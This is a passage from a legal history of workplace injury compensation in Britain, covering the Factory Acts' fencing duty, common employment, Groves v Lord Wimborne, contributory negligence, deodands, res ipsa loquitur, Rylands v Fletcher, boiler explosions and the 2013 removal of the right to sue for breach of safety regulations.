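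A worker had to notify the employer of the injury within six weeks and start a claim within six months. Domestic servants and seamen had no rights under the Act.

Employers soon avoided the Act altogether by having workers agree not to claim under it. An MP had predicted during the 1876 debate that employers would make workers sign away any new rights before hiring them. In *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley* (1882), a colliery worker had agreed to seek compensation only from an accident club, to which his employer also contributed, and not to claim under the Act. He died in an accident and his widow sued. The court held that the agreement was valid and bound her as well. It did not think the agreement was against public policy, because the agreement affected at most the interests of workers and not those of society as a whole.

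The decision allowed an employer to make such an agreement a condition of the job. A worker might benefit if the club paid promptly for every accident, including those in which nobody was negligent. But the employer could also offer much less than the Act provided, and someone who needed the work had little power to refuse. In 1893 the government introduced a Bill to ban these agreements, but the House of Lords insisted on allowing some of them, and the government dropped the Bill in 1894.

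### The end of common employment

Parliament introduced no-fault compensation in 1897, but employers could still use the defence of common employment against workers who sued for full damages. The House of Lords narrowed this defence in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co v English* (1937), holding that an employer remained responsible for providing competent staff, proper equipment and a safe system of work even if he had delegated the task to a manager. The ruling removed much of the protection that owners had had since *Wilson v Merry*, but an employer could still escape liability for an ordinary workmate's carelessness.

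Employers were still using the defence of common employment in the 1940s. In *Kelly v. James Spencer & Co* (1948, i-law), a dock labourer sued a firm over injuries he blamed partly on another man working on the ship. A dock labour scheme had allocated both men to the firm. The firm pleaded common employment, so the court had to consider whether a worker allocated in this way had implicitly agreed to bear the risk of his workmates' carelessness.

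The Law Reform (Personal Injuries) Act 1948 abolished the defence of common employment and repealed the 1880 Act. It also voided any term in an employment contract that excluded or limited an employer's liability for injuries caused by a fellow worker's negligence, so employers could not restore the defence by having workers agree to it.

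## How breaking the fencing law became a ground for damages

Ann's one way to sue Holt without proving negligence was an action for breach of statutory duty, claiming damages for Holt's failure to do what the Factory Act required. But the 1878 Act imposed a fine for an unfenced wheel and gave her no express right to damages. Judges did not settle until 1898 whether Parliament had meant the fine to be the only consequence.

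### Elizabeth Cottrell's claim

Elizabeth Cottrell sued before occupiers had any statutory duty to fence machinery. An unfenced shaft had caught her dress and injured her badly, and Lord Ashley paid for her lawsuit against the mill-owner, Samuel Stocks. Stocks agreed to pay £100, plus £600 in costs for the leading barrister Cresswell Cresswell.

The case was almost certainly heard at the Liverpool summer assizes of 1840, as Stein says, rather than in 1842, the date Raw gives. Cresswell became a judge in January 1842, so he could not have appeared as a barrister at Liverpool later that year. Stein's account also draws, through a biographer, on Ashley's diaries for 1840.

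Cottrell's lawyers must have relied on the common law. Because Stocks conceded, the judge never had to rule on whether a mill-owner owed his workers a safe shaft. The costs came to more than fifteen years' pay for a weaver earning fifteen shillings a week, so few injured workers could have risked such a case without a patron.

The 1844 Act created a definite duty that workers could rely on, and the Home Office hoped some of them would use it. In a circular of March 1854, it warned manufacturers that officials would encourage the friends of injured workers to sue. The *Household Words* article that reported this, now on Dickens Journals Online, also showed how ineffective the fines could be. One large firm had paid £10 and a guinea in costs after its neglect killed a woman.

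An early claim failed because of the Act's wording. In *Coe v Platt* (1852), an unfenced shaft had caught a thirteen-year-old girl's clothes. According to Raw, Baron Alderson held that the shaft had to be fenced only while it was moving for a manufacturing process, so the occupier had not broken the law. Parliament removed that limit in 1895.

### A fine as well as damages

*Couch v Steel* (1854) was the first case to separate the fine from the damages. A statute required shipowners to carry medicines and imposed a penalty on those who did not. A sailor who had fallen ill on a ship without them sued the owner, and the Court of Queen's Bench held that the penalty did not rule out his claim. The penalty punished a wrong to the public, but it did not compensate the sailor for his own loss.

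Lord Campbell, the Chief Justice, decided two factory cases in 1856. In *Doel v Sheppard*, the occupiers argued that they did not have to fence a shaft that was not dangerous. Campbell replied that they could not "pick and choose", and that their reading would amount to repealing the Act. Manufacturers had been waiting for this ruling on overhead shafts, and Harriet Martineau complained that nobody could comply with it. A worker caught by an unfenced shaft could now win without proving that a reasonable person would have thought it dangerous.

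In *Caswell v Worth*, however, the injured worker lost even though the occupier had broken the Act. Campbell said that Parliament had not meant to protect people from the "consequences of their own misconduct". If "misconduct" included ordinary carelessness, contributory negligence would be as strong a defence to a claim under the statute as to one for negligence.

*Clarke v Holmes* was more favourable to the worker. Holmes was an overlooker whose job included oiling a scutching machine, which beat fibre to clean it. The machine's fence had been missing for a year, despite his frequent complaints, when the machine tore off his arm. He won in the Court of Exchequer in 1861 and again on appeal in 1862. The appeal judges relied partly on the employer's promise to repair the fence, but Raw also treats the case as authority that common employment was no defence when the employer had broken a statutory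 duty. Mr Justice Byles said that judges should not stretch a rule about "ordinary or domestic life" to cover dangerous machinery.

In *Britton v Great Western Cotton* (1872), a claim over a worker's death, the Court of Exchequer weakened *Caswell* by disapproving of it. Baron Bramwell did not join in the criticism.

By the early 1870s an injured worker therefore had a reasonable case for damages under the Factory Acts, but two developments then put it in doubt. In *Atkinson v Newcastle Waterworks* (1877), the owner of a burned timber yard sued a water company for failing to keep up the pressure a statute required. The owner lost, and Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, questioned *Couch v Steel*. Cairns thought that by providing penalties, Parliament had shown it did not intend a right to damages as well. The following year, Parliament left the publicly funded damages action out of the new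 Factory Act but kept a fine of up to £100 for injuries. An employer could now argue that Parliament had considered what an injured worker should receive and had chosen the fine.

### The steam winch at Dowlais

A boy named Groves worked a steam winch at Lord Wimborne's ironworks at Dowlais in South Wales. Someone had removed the guard from the winch's revolving cog-wheels, and there was none during the six months he worked there. The wheels caught his right arm, and surgeons had to amputate the forearm.

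Groves sued under section 5 of the 1878 Act, which Parliament had amended in 1891 to cover all dangerous parts of machinery. Without the amendment, Lord Wimborne would probably have had no duty to fence the winch until an inspector objected to it.

The Court of Appeal decided for Groves in *Groves v Lord Wimborne* (1898). Lord Justice Vaughan Williams started from the presumption that if a statute imposes a duty for the benefit of a class of people, a member of that class who is injured by a breach can sue, unless the statute indicates otherwise. To decide whether it did, he considered the whole Act, including the kind of injury a breach was likely to cause, the size of the penalty and the kind of person who might have to pay it.

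Lord Justice Smith had no doubt that Groves could have sued if section 5 had carried no fine. The court therefore had to decide whether the fine took that right away. Smith thought it important that Parliament had passed the Act for workers in factories and workshops, not for the public at large. A water company, by contrast, supplied a whole town, and a right to damages might have made it the insurer of every building there.

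The judges drew their best arguments from the fine. Lord Justice Rigby pointed out that it could never exceed £100, even for a death or the loss of a limb, and called it "monstrous" to suppose that Parliament had meant victims to receive no more. For a boy who might have earned ten shillings a week, £100 was less than four years' pay. Rigby added that the victim had no right to any of the fine.

A diligent occupier could also pass the fine on to a subordinate, such as a winchman. If the fine had been the only remedy, compensation for a boy who had lost an arm might have depended on how much the magistrates thought the winchman could afford.

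Lord Wimborne's argument had some force. Parliament had called the £100 "penal compensation", so it had evidently thought about victims as well as punishment, and it could easily have added a right to damages if it had wanted one. But it had given the victim only a chance of some money, at a minister's discretion. Parliament probably did not mean this to replace a claim for the whole loss. More likely, few members had considered the question. The judges presented their conclusion as what Parliament had intended, although much of their reasoning was about what would be fair to the worker.

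### Why it did not matter who removed the guard

Common employment would probably have defeated Groves if he had sued for negligence. Whoever took the guard off, or failed to replace it, was likely a fellow employee, and under *Wilson v Merry* even a manager counted as one.

The Court of Appeal held that the defence did not apply to a breach of the fencing duty. Groves did not need to hold his employer responsible for another worker's carelessness, because Parliament had placed the duty on Lord Wimborne himself, as the occupier. He could tell his managers to see to the guards, but if they failed, he had still broken the Act, whether or not any employee was at fault.

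Mill owners were now liable for damages even when their diligence spared them the fine. Ann could therefore sue Holt for her whole loss, even if the magistrates convicted Pickup instead of him.

*Is the Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 Fit for Purpose?* notes that workers made less use of the decision than they might have, because the no-fault scheme of 1897 drew their attention away from claims for damages. They could not receive both damages and compensation under the scheme.

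### What a worker had to prove

Once the courts had accepted that a statute gave a right to damages, the injured person had to establish four things:

1. The defendant had a duty and broke it. The girl in *Coe v Platt* failed on this point because the law did not require a fence at the moment the shaft caught her.
2. The injured person belonged to the class that the statute protected. Section 5 protected people employed in the factory, so Groves qualified. A customer who had come to collect an order probably would not have.
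3. The harm was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and the sea washed them overboard. The pens would have saved them, but their owner lost because the purpose of the rule was to stop disease from spreading among animals.
4. The breach caused the harm. If a strap had snapped and struck Ann while the cover was off the wheels, she could not have recovered for the missing cover, because putting it back would not have protected her from the strap.

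The third requirement is the most open to criticism. It denied Gorris damages for sheep he would have kept if the shipowner had obeyed the law, even though the shipowner had saved money by disobeying it. But without a limit like this, a person who broke a narrow technical rule might have to pay for losses that had nothing to do with the reason for the rule. The result can depend on how narrowly a court describes that reason. If the House of Lords had said in 1946 that a fence was meant to protect workers from dangerous machinery, not just to keep them out of it, the woman hit by a fragment from a circular saw could have met this requirement.

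### Agreeing to an illegal danger

An employer might still argue that the worker had known about the missing guard and accepted the risk. The Queen's Bench Division rejected this defence for statutory claims in *Baddeley v Earl Granville* (1887). Rules made under the Coal Mines Regulation Act 1872 required a banksman to be at the top of the shaft, controlling the signals, whenever men were travelling in it. The colliery regularly did without one at night. Baddeley was killed on his way up when a boy gave the engineman the wrong signal. He had known about the practice, but the court held that this did not defeat the claim.

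One of the judges was Mr Justice Wills, who ten years later set the test for dangerous machinery in *Hindle*. He reasoned that letting a miner accept the risk of having no banksman would in effect let him and his employer agree to break the law. The rule also protected the other men in the shaft, and Baddeley could not give up their protection for them.

This was consistent with *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley*, decided five years earlier, because the collier there had only agreed not to claim money under the Employers' Liability Act. Baddeley's supposed agreement would have let the colliery keep running the shaft in a way Parliament had made illegal. But the two arrangements may have seemed much the same to a worker who needed the job.

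American courts divided over the same question. In *Knisley v Pratt* (1896), a woman lost an arm in cog-wheels that a New York statute required her employer to guard. New York's highest court held that she had accepted the risk because it was obvious and she kept working. The court reasoned that the statute gave her a protection she could waive, and that nothing in it showed the legislature meant to abolish the old defence of accepted risk.

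A federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Narramore v Cleveland, Cincinnati, Chicago & St. Louis Railway* (1899). Narramore, a railway worker in Ohio, caught his foot in a gap between the rails that state law required the company to block. Judge William Howard Taft treated assumption of risk as a term of the employment contract and held that courts should not enforce such a term when it excused a crime. He relied partly on *Baddeley*.

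Taft had the better argument, because an unguarded cog-wheel is usually plain to see, and so under *Knisley* the workers most exposed to it could almost never recover damages. An employer could have improved his legal position by leaving the danger in full view until his workers got used to it. The New York court abandoned *Knisley* in 1912.

### The worker's own carelessness

The judges were much less willing to give up contributory negligence. Vaughan Williams himself said in *Groves* that it could still be a defence, although the decision did not depend on it. Other judges made similar comments without having to apply them.

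In *Iles v Abercarn Welsh Flannel Co* (1886), a girl was climbing a factory staircase with a skein of yarn over her arm when a fourteen-year-old boy grabbed her ankle. She swung the yarn at him, and it caught in an unfenced shaft and pulled her arm in. The county court judge held that employers should expect children to play at work, and that contributory negligence was no defence anyway. The higher court upheld her damages, but only because it saw no evidence that she had been negligent, and it suggested that the defence would have worked if she had been.

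The High Court of Australia examined the problem much more fully in *Bourke v. Butterfield & Lewis Ltd* (1926). Arthur Bourke worked a guillotine at a cardboard factory in Sydney. On 27 May 1925 he finished for the day, sat down beside a workmate's machine and put his foot on a spoke of its unfenced gear-wheel to unlace his boot. The wheel moved and crushed his foot, which surgeons later amputated.

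The jury found that the wheel was dangerous and that the lack of a fence had caused the injury. It also found that the accident would not have happened without Bourke's negligence. It awarded him £350, but the Supreme Court of New South Wales overturned the award, holding that contributory negligence was a complete defence.

The High Court restored the award. Three judges reasoned that Parliament had made the law to protect careless workers as well as careful ones, since there would be little need for fences if nobody was ever careless. If employers could use a worker's carelessness as a defence, they would escape liability for the accidents that the fence should have prevented. It also did not matter that Bourke was attending to his boot instead of his work, because the Act protected everyone who was lawfully in the factory as an employee.

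The three judges did set a limit, holding an employer responsible for a worker's negligence but not for his "misconduct", such as deliberately inviting an injury or taking an unnecessary risk purely for his own purposes. They quoted a Scottish judge who had distinguished an inadvertent mistake at a machine from putting a hand into it out of "mere wanton bravado". This gives "misconduct", the word Campbell had used in *Caswell*, a more sensible meaning. The line can still be hard to draw. Bourke put his foot on the wheel deliberately and for his own convenience, yet the judges had to treat this as thoughtlessness.

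Another member of the court, Mr Justice Isaacs, was more concerned about prevention. The highest ordinary fine for an unfenced machine in New South Wales was £10. In an earlier case, nearly a year before Bourke's accident, he had urged the legislature to reconsider that limit, and he now repeated the request. Employers had much more to fear from an award like Bourke's, which was thirty-five times the maximum fine.

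English law took the other course in 1940, when the House of Lords held in a colliery case that contributory negligence was a defence to a claim for breach of statutory duty, though it told judges to make allowance for fatigue, noise and repetitive work. A worker found negligent even after that allowance could recover nothing until the Act of 1945 let courts divide the loss. If Bourke's case had come before an English court after that, he would probably have won reduced damages, which seems fairer than full damages or none.

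### Parliament removes the action in 2013

Regulations under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gradually replaced the old fencing sections. Section 47 of that Act made the presumption from *Groves* statutory for these regulations. Gatehouse Chambers' *Employers’ liability, public liability and disclosure* (2014) quotes wording under which a breach that caused damage was actionable "except in so far as the regulations provide otherwise".

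Section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* reversed this. A breach of health and safety regulations no longer gives anyone a right to damages unless other regulations specifically provide for one. The government made an exception for certain duties to pregnant workers and new mothers, but not for machine guarding. Grubb's *Civil war?* records that the House of Lords voted against the change on 6 March 2013 and gave way on 22 April. The change applies to breaches from 1 October 2013. Inspectors can still prosecute an employer for an unguarded machine, but a worker injured by it has to prove negligence to win damages.

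The change was meant to be fairer to careful employers. According to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, Professor Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review of safety law had found that some regulations made employers pay compensation even when they had done everything reasonable to protect their staff. *Stark v Post Office* (2000) was the best-known example. Part of the front brake on a postman's bicycle broke and threw him over the handlebars. Even a thorough inspection would not have found the defect, but the Post Office had to pay because the regulations required work equipment to be in good repair.

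Löfstedt had recommended a review of the provisions that imposed strict liability, but section 69 removed the right to sue under almost all the regulations, including those that required an employer to do only what was reasonably practicable. In claims under those regulations, the employer generally had to prove that he could not reasonably have done more. Now the worker must prove that the employer could reasonably have done more, often from maintenance records and risk assessments that the employer holds.

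Critics also relied on European law, because many of the regulations implemented European directives. Trotman argued in *Health And Safety At Work: Back to 1898* that a country could not use a law implementing those directives to lower an existing standard. The law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2013) pointed out that workers might still enforce the directives directly against public bodies, which would have left a hospital porter better protected than someone doing the same job for a private company. These objections have lost most of their force since Britain left the European Union.

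The regulations still matter in court. Morton Fraser MacRoberts predicted that injured workers would use them as evidence of what a reasonable employer should do, and advised employers to keep complying. For many accidents, this should lead to the same result as before. Barnard (2015), in *The effect of ERRA on personal injury claims*, called the change small but significant.

Groves would probably still win today. His employer had left dangerous cog-wheels unguarded for at least six months, which a court would almost certainly find negligent, and the defence of common employment no longer exists. A postman injured as Stark was would have a much weaker claim, because he would have to show that somebody, such as the maker of the brake, had been at fault.

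## Accidents for which no person could be blamed

Stark's brake broke because of a hidden defect. Nineteenth-century axles, boilers and driving belts failed in the same way, and an injured person who could not show that anyone had been careless had no claim for negligence. The law had a few other ways of dealing with such accidents. The oldest was to confiscate the thing that had caused a death, which did not require a guilty person.

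### Forfeiting the object

Until 1846 a coroner's jury could declare that an animal or object had caused a death. It then became a deodand, meaning a gift to God, and its owner had to forfeit it or pay the value the jury set. The proceeds went to the Crown, or to a local landowner or institution to which the Crown had granted the right to collect them.

Juries had a great deal of freedom in choosing a deodand and setting its value. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a man who climbed a ladder to work on a church near Bedford in 1272, saw two pigeons in the belfry, went in after them and fell to his death. The jury declared the ladder a deodand and valued it at sixpence, although the man had already left it when he fell. The local prior had taken the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling suggests that the jurors may have been punishing him. So juries could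 take fault into account, even though a deodand did not legally depend on it.

Deodand money sometimes reached the dead person's family. In 1825 a London labourer fell down a hole while carrying a cask of ginger, and his widow received the £10 deodand on the cask. She was paid for an accident at work, apparently without having to prove that anybody had been careless, twelve years before the judges rejected Charles Priestley's claim. But she had no right to the money, because the jury could have declared no deodand or the Crown could have kept it.

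Deodands did little for mill-workers. A factory sub-inspector told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that juries rarely imposed them on machinery, though one jury had put a £10 deodand on a steam-engine after its boiler exploded (Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

Railway deaths made the deodand important again. According to a law magazine of 1841, awards had risen in the previous year to £500, £800 and finally £2,000. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslide at Sonning in Berkshire. The company had placed its third-class passengers near the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed their coaches. Nine people died. Nobody had caused the landslide, but the jury attached "great blame" to the company for how it had arranged the train and imposed a deodand of £1,000.

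Railway companies sent lawyers to these inquests and challenged the large awards in the Court of Queen's Bench, which struck down several on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, the coroner for Middlesex and a radical MP, presided over an inquest that imposed £2,000 on a railway for continuing to employ a man who had already committed serious offences. He had the Attorney General and another leading barrister check the paperwork, and both thought the award would stand, but the judges struck it down.

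### What families received in exchange

In April 1846 Lord Campbell asked the House of Lords to abolish deodands, citing Wakley's conclusion that they were useless. He also introduced a second Bill to let families sue over deaths caused by negligence. At that time a passenger who broke a leg through a railway's negligence could recover damages, but the family of a passenger killed by the same negligence could not. The usual justification was that life was too valuable to price. Hansard records Lord Brougham's reply that because the law could not put an infinite value on a life, it put no value on it.

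Campbell expected resistance in the Commons, where he had heard that a single railway company could muster eighty votes. One MP, Stuart Wortley, defended the deodand as "a cheap and ready compensation" for poor people, who could not afford a lawsuit. But both Bills passed by large majorities and became law within eight days of each other in August.

The UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* let only close relatives claim when a "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default" had caused a death. They could succeed only if the dead person could have sued had he lived, so an employer could use the defence of common employment against a widow as he could have against her husband. An article on Dickens Journals Online pointed out that a niece who depended entirely on her uncle could claim nothing for his death, however reckless the railway had been, and that every claim required proof that the accident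 was preventable.

The legal scholar Donal Nolan defends the Act as a pragmatic and rational response to wrongful death, in a chapter summarised in Legal History Blog's *Nolan on the Fatal Accidents Act* (2017). His case is good where somebody wrongfully caused the death, since damages for the family's loss were plainly better than a forfeit that might go to the lord of the manor. But when nobody was at fault, the family lost the small chance of receiving money that it had before. After 1846 the widow of the man with the ginger would have had to prove that someone other than her husband's workmates had carelessly left the hole open.

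### Defects nobody could find

*Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869) settled who bore the loss when a hidden defect injured a railway passenger. The metal tyre on a carriage wheel had broken because of a flaw in the weld that no ordinary test could have found. Readhead argued that by selling him a ticket, the company had promised him a carriage fit for the journey.

The Court of Exchequer Chamber held that the company had promised only to take due care. Carriers of goods had long been liable for losses without proof of carelessness, but the judges refused to extend this rule to passengers. They thought it unjust to read into the contract a promise that the company could not keep, since no amount of care would guarantee that every wheel was sound.

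This reasoning confuses a promise that no wheel would ever break with a promise to pay passengers if one did. The company could not make the first promise, but it could easily have made the second and added the cost to its fares. Mr Justice Blackburn had come closer to this view in a lower court, where he dissented because he thought that a carrier should guarantee its carriages in much the same way as a shipowner guaranteed that a ship was seaworthy.

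Workers were in a similar position. An employer had to take reasonable care over his equipment but did not guarantee it. The House of Lords still applied this rule in 1959, in the case of a worker whose eye was hurt because of a hidden defect in a tool. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Davie v. New Merton Board Mills Ltd. and Another* (1959) notes that reputable makers had made the tool negligently and that the employer had bought it from a reputable supplier. The employer was not liable for the makers' mistake. Parliament reversed this result in 1969, but an injured worker still had to show that the defect was somebody's fault.

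A worker had a stronger claim if the hidden defect was in the guard, because the duty to fence was absolute. If the defect was in the machine itself, he had to prove negligence, at least after *Carroll*.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Some accidents looked blameless only because the victim could not find out what had happened. On 18 July, probably in 1863, a man named Byrne was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from an upper window and hit him on the shoulder. He remembered nothing. One witness had seen the barrel strike him and another had seen it fall, but neither knew why it fell. The trial judge dismissed the case because there was no evidence of negligence.

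The Court of Exchequer gave Byrne his £50 in November 1863. In the argument recorded in English Reports' *Byrne v. Boadle*, the dealer's barrister said that his client's men might have used the utmost care and the best equipment, and that Byrne had to prove otherwise. Chief Baron Pollock answered that in some cases *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". A barrel, he said, could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and it would be preposterous to make the injured man call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. Baron Bramwell added that the dealer knew how the accident had happened and had chosen not to tell the jury.

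*Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865) turned this into a general test. Bags of sugar had fallen on a customs officer as he passed a dock warehouse. The court held that a jury could infer carelessness if the defendant or his servants had been managing the thing that caused the injury and such an accident does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care. The defendant could defeat the inference by offering an explanation.

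The rule therefore made the person who had the information produce it, without making anyone liable for a blameless accident. If the flour dealer had shown that a sound-looking rope had snapped because of an invisible flaw, Byrne might well have lost. But a defendant who relied on a hidden flaw had to support that defence with evidence. In *Pearce v. Round Oak Steel Works Ltd* (1969), part of a second-hand machine fell on a worker because of a defect that routine inspection would not have revealed. The employer called no evidence about how it had bought the machine or what checks it had made at the time, and the Court of Appeal held it liable.

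Victorian workers got much less from the rule than passers-by did. If the barrel had hit one of the dealer's own carters, the jury could have drawn the same inference, but the careless person would probably have been a workmate, and the doctrine of common employment would have defeated the claim. The inference was also harder to draw when the victim had been running the machine, because a weaver hit by a shuttle from her own loom could not easily say that somebody else had been managing it.

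### Dangerous things that escaped

Judges went furthest towards strict liability in a case about a reservoir. John Rylands had hired competent contractors to build it near his mill in Lancashire. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself.

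In 1866, Blackburn held in the Exchequer Chamber that the defendant was liable. A person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), though Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. The judges may have had recent disasters in mind, such as the 1864 failure of a dam above Sheffield, which caused a flood that killed at least 238 people.

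Bramwell gave an economic argument for this kind of liability in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a farmer's haystack. He reasoned that the owner should pay for the damage out of what the engine earned, and that if it earned too little to cover the damage, it did the public more harm than good and ought to stop running. The same argument applies to a machine that injures the people who work it. Yet Bramwell had ruled against the workman's side in *Dynen v Leach*. For him the difference was that the sugar worker had consented to the risk by staying in the job, while the farmer had never consented.

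Even without the question of consent, the rule in *Rylands* was of little use inside a factory, because the dangerous thing had to escape from the defendant's land. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Read v J. Lyons & Co* (1946). Read was working for the Ministry of Supply as an inspector in a factory that made high-explosive shells when a shell exploded, killing a man and injuring her and others. She did not allege negligence (*Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd*, Lloyd's Law Reports, 1946). She argued that anyone who made such shells should be strictly liable to people inside the factory as well as outside it. She lost because the explosion had not escaped from the premises.

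A passer-by injured on the road by the same explosion would have had a better case, so the people nearest the danger had the weakest claim. Lord Macmillan, however, doubted whether the rule covered personal injuries at all.

### Boilers

A boiler explosion could kill people outside a factory as well as inside it. In 1870, a witness told a parliamentary committee about a boiler that burst in a bobbin factory next to a school while the children were playing outside. The building fell on twenty-five of them and killed eight.

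The fencing law did not cover boilers. Bartrip gives recorded totals of 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, rising to 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Better recording and the spread of steam power account for part of the increase. Engineers had also moved to much higher pressures, and many people in charge of boilers did not understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers underneath four storeys of workers.

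Someone was to blame for most of these explosions. But until the 1880s the only official investigation was an inquest, which required a death, and neither the jurors nor most of the witnesses understood boilers. Fairbairn complained that juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, and that owners took it as a licence to carry on as before. Juries sometimes returned this verdict even when they blamed someone. After an explosion at a Wapping saw-mill killed a bricklayer in 1852, the jury found "accidental death" but added that the owner was guilty of great neglect, according to an item on Dickens Journals Online.

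Fairbairn's answer was private inspection. In January 1855 he and 271 steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler, and the Association's inspectors examined and reported on the boilers. Fairbairn wanted safer boilers, and he said openly that he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

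The Association at first refused to insure its members because it thought insurance would encourage carelessness. Many owners disliked paying for an inspection that left the whole risk with them, and in 1859 a rival company began to offer inspection and insurance together. The Association lost business, and in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded. Insurance gave the inspecting body a reason to inspect well, but only if the policy was large enough. Owners often insured a boiler for a nominal £100 to get a cheap inspection, and the company then sometimes decided that the risk was too small to be worth inspecting.

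These arrangements also did not settle what injured workers or neighbours were owed. Paying them would not have cost much. In the 1860s recorded explosions killed about 71 people a year and injured about 93. At £150 for each death, which Ashworth's widow received, and £100 for each injury, which Elizabeth Cottrell received, the total would have been about £20,000 a year. Engineers thought at least 100,000 boilers were in use, so this comes to no more than four shillings a boiler a year.

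But four shillings is much less than the thirty the Association charged for inspection. Making owners pay for every injury would not have given the average owner enough reason to have his boiler inspected, unless he also counted the risk to his building and his business. This liability would have mattered more to the owner of a worn-out boiler, whose risk was far above average.

Voluntary inspection failed to reach those owners. In 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, at most a fifth of the total, and some witnesses thought these mostly belonged to firms that were already careful. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could not order the owner to stop using it. His company could only refuse to renew the insurance, and its chairman knew of boilers that had stayed in use after such a refusal and exploded.

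The parliamentary committee of 1870–71 rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would stop feeling responsible for their boilers. The committee was not neutral, since its chairman helped to run the Manchester Association and nine of its members sat for Lancashire constituencies. Even so, its proposals on liability went further than anything the judges had done for workers. It wanted to make the owner of a burst boiler prove that the cause was beyond his control, and to abolish the doctrine of common employment. Together these changes would have given workers what Byrne had received as a passer-by, with a heavier burden of proof on the defendant. A Bill to carry out the main proposals ran out of time in 1871 and failed again in 1872.

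The Boiler Explosions Act 1882 did much less. It required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, which could order an inquiry into the cause whether or not anyone had died. The Act did not provide for inspecting boilers before they burst, testing the competence of the people in charge of them or compensating victims. At first it also excluded boilers in mines and private houses.

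The trade unions had wanted certificates for boiler-minders, but they supported the Act because its official inquiries could help injured workers claim damages under the Employers' Liability Act, passed two years earlier. An inquiry could not award damages, but a finding that neglect had caused an explosion would give a worker better evidence for a claim.

Deaths had fallen well before the Act, from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 40 in 1881. They averaged 29 a year from 1883 to 1885. Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain but points to private inspection, better management and stronger boilers, which makers had begun to build from mild steel instead of wrought iron. The inquiries may have helped later, but Bartrip says the published reports were mostly descriptive, with few suggestions for reform.

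### The unexpected stroke

In *Eaves v Morris Motors*, Eaves was taking bolts out of a block in a machine when the machine moved, though it should have been still. ICLR's *Eaves v Morris Motors Ltd* (1961), a summary of the law report, calls this movement an "uncovenanted stroke". It brought Eaves into contact with one of the bolts, which injured him, and he sued under section 14 of the Factories Act 1937.

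On 5 July 1961 the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision and rejected the claim under section 14. The case raised the questions of whether the employer had to fence against material in a moving machine and whether it had to fence against movements that nobody could foresee. Three weeks later, when the court decided *Sparrow*, Lord Justice Sellers explained that section 14 did not require a fence against the bolt that hurt Eaves, because the bolt was material the machine was working on. On that ground Eaves would have lost even if the stroke had been predictable.

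*Eaves* is therefore poor authority for a general rule that employers could ignore unforeseeable movements. Under the test in *Hindle*, if a part was harmless at rest and nobody could have expected it to move while a worker's hands were near it, a court might well find that it was not dangerous and did not need a fence. But if the part was dangerous in its ordinary working, the employer had to fence it, and it was no defence that the accident had happened in an unexpected way. The Court of Appeal held this in *Millard v Serck Tubes* (1969), where metal waste had pulled a man's hand into a drill that was not fully guarded.

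Lord Justice Holroyd Pearce, one of the judges in *Eaves*, said that the decisions on flying pieces had left a gap "which neither logic nor common sense appears to justify". The passage was read out in the Lords in 1963 and recorded in Hansard.

Later regulations partly closed the gap by requiring equipment to be in good repair. In *Ball v Street* (2005), part of a hay-making machine broke off and hit a farmer in the eye. The trade magazine *Building* reported that the Court of Appeal found a breach of the 1998 regulations because the machine had not been in good repair, and held that it didn't matter that the accident was unforeseeable. Since the 2013 change, someone hurt in the same way would usually lose, because it is hard to prove negligence when nobody could have foreseen the accident.

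## Compensation without proof of fault

Edwin Chadwick, the factory commissioner, thought whoever installed a machine should pay for the injuries it caused, including those nobody could have avoided. His 1833 plan would have given injured workers their medical costs and half wages unless they had committed gross misconduct. A spinner hurt by a hidden flaw in a wheel would therefore have received as much as one hurt because an overlooker had left the cover off.

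Chadwick argued that employers were in the best position to prevent accidents, because they chose the machinery and controlled how people worked beside it. They could also add the cost of injuries to the price of their goods, which an injured worker could not do.

The government did not adopt the plan. On 13 August 1833, Poulett Thomson opposed an amendment on fencing, arguing that a mill-owner whose culpable negligence caused a death would already be "responsible at common law" (Hansard, *Factories Regulation*). Four years later, the Court of Exchequer rejected Charles Priestley's claim.

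Chadwick returned to the subject in 1846, after many deaths among the labourers building the railways. His essay appeared with others by Roberton and Rawlinson in *Papers read before the Statistical Society of Manchester*. The papers described men working day and night, Sundays included, to finish a tunnel on the line between Sheffield and Manchester. Speculators got contracts from inexperienced directors and sublet the work to small contractors, who had little capital and saved money by neglecting precautions.

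Chadwick wanted the law to make those who invested in dangerous works pay for lost lives and limbs. The Spectator's *Responsibility of Employers in Works of Danger* (1846) supported his proposal. It compared the payments to the pensions of soldiers and sailors, and complained that distant parishes were supporting the maimed and orphaned while the railway companies paid dividends. It argued that directors would take precautions only once they found it "cheaper to guard against accidents than to support their victims".

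That argument works for accidents that somebody can prevent for less than the compensation would cost. If an accident is unavoidable, making the employer pay cannot prevent it, unless it discourages him from running the machine at all. The main reason to pay those victims is fairness, because the employer profits from the machine and can spread the loss over everything it produces.

### The rival plan of the 1890s

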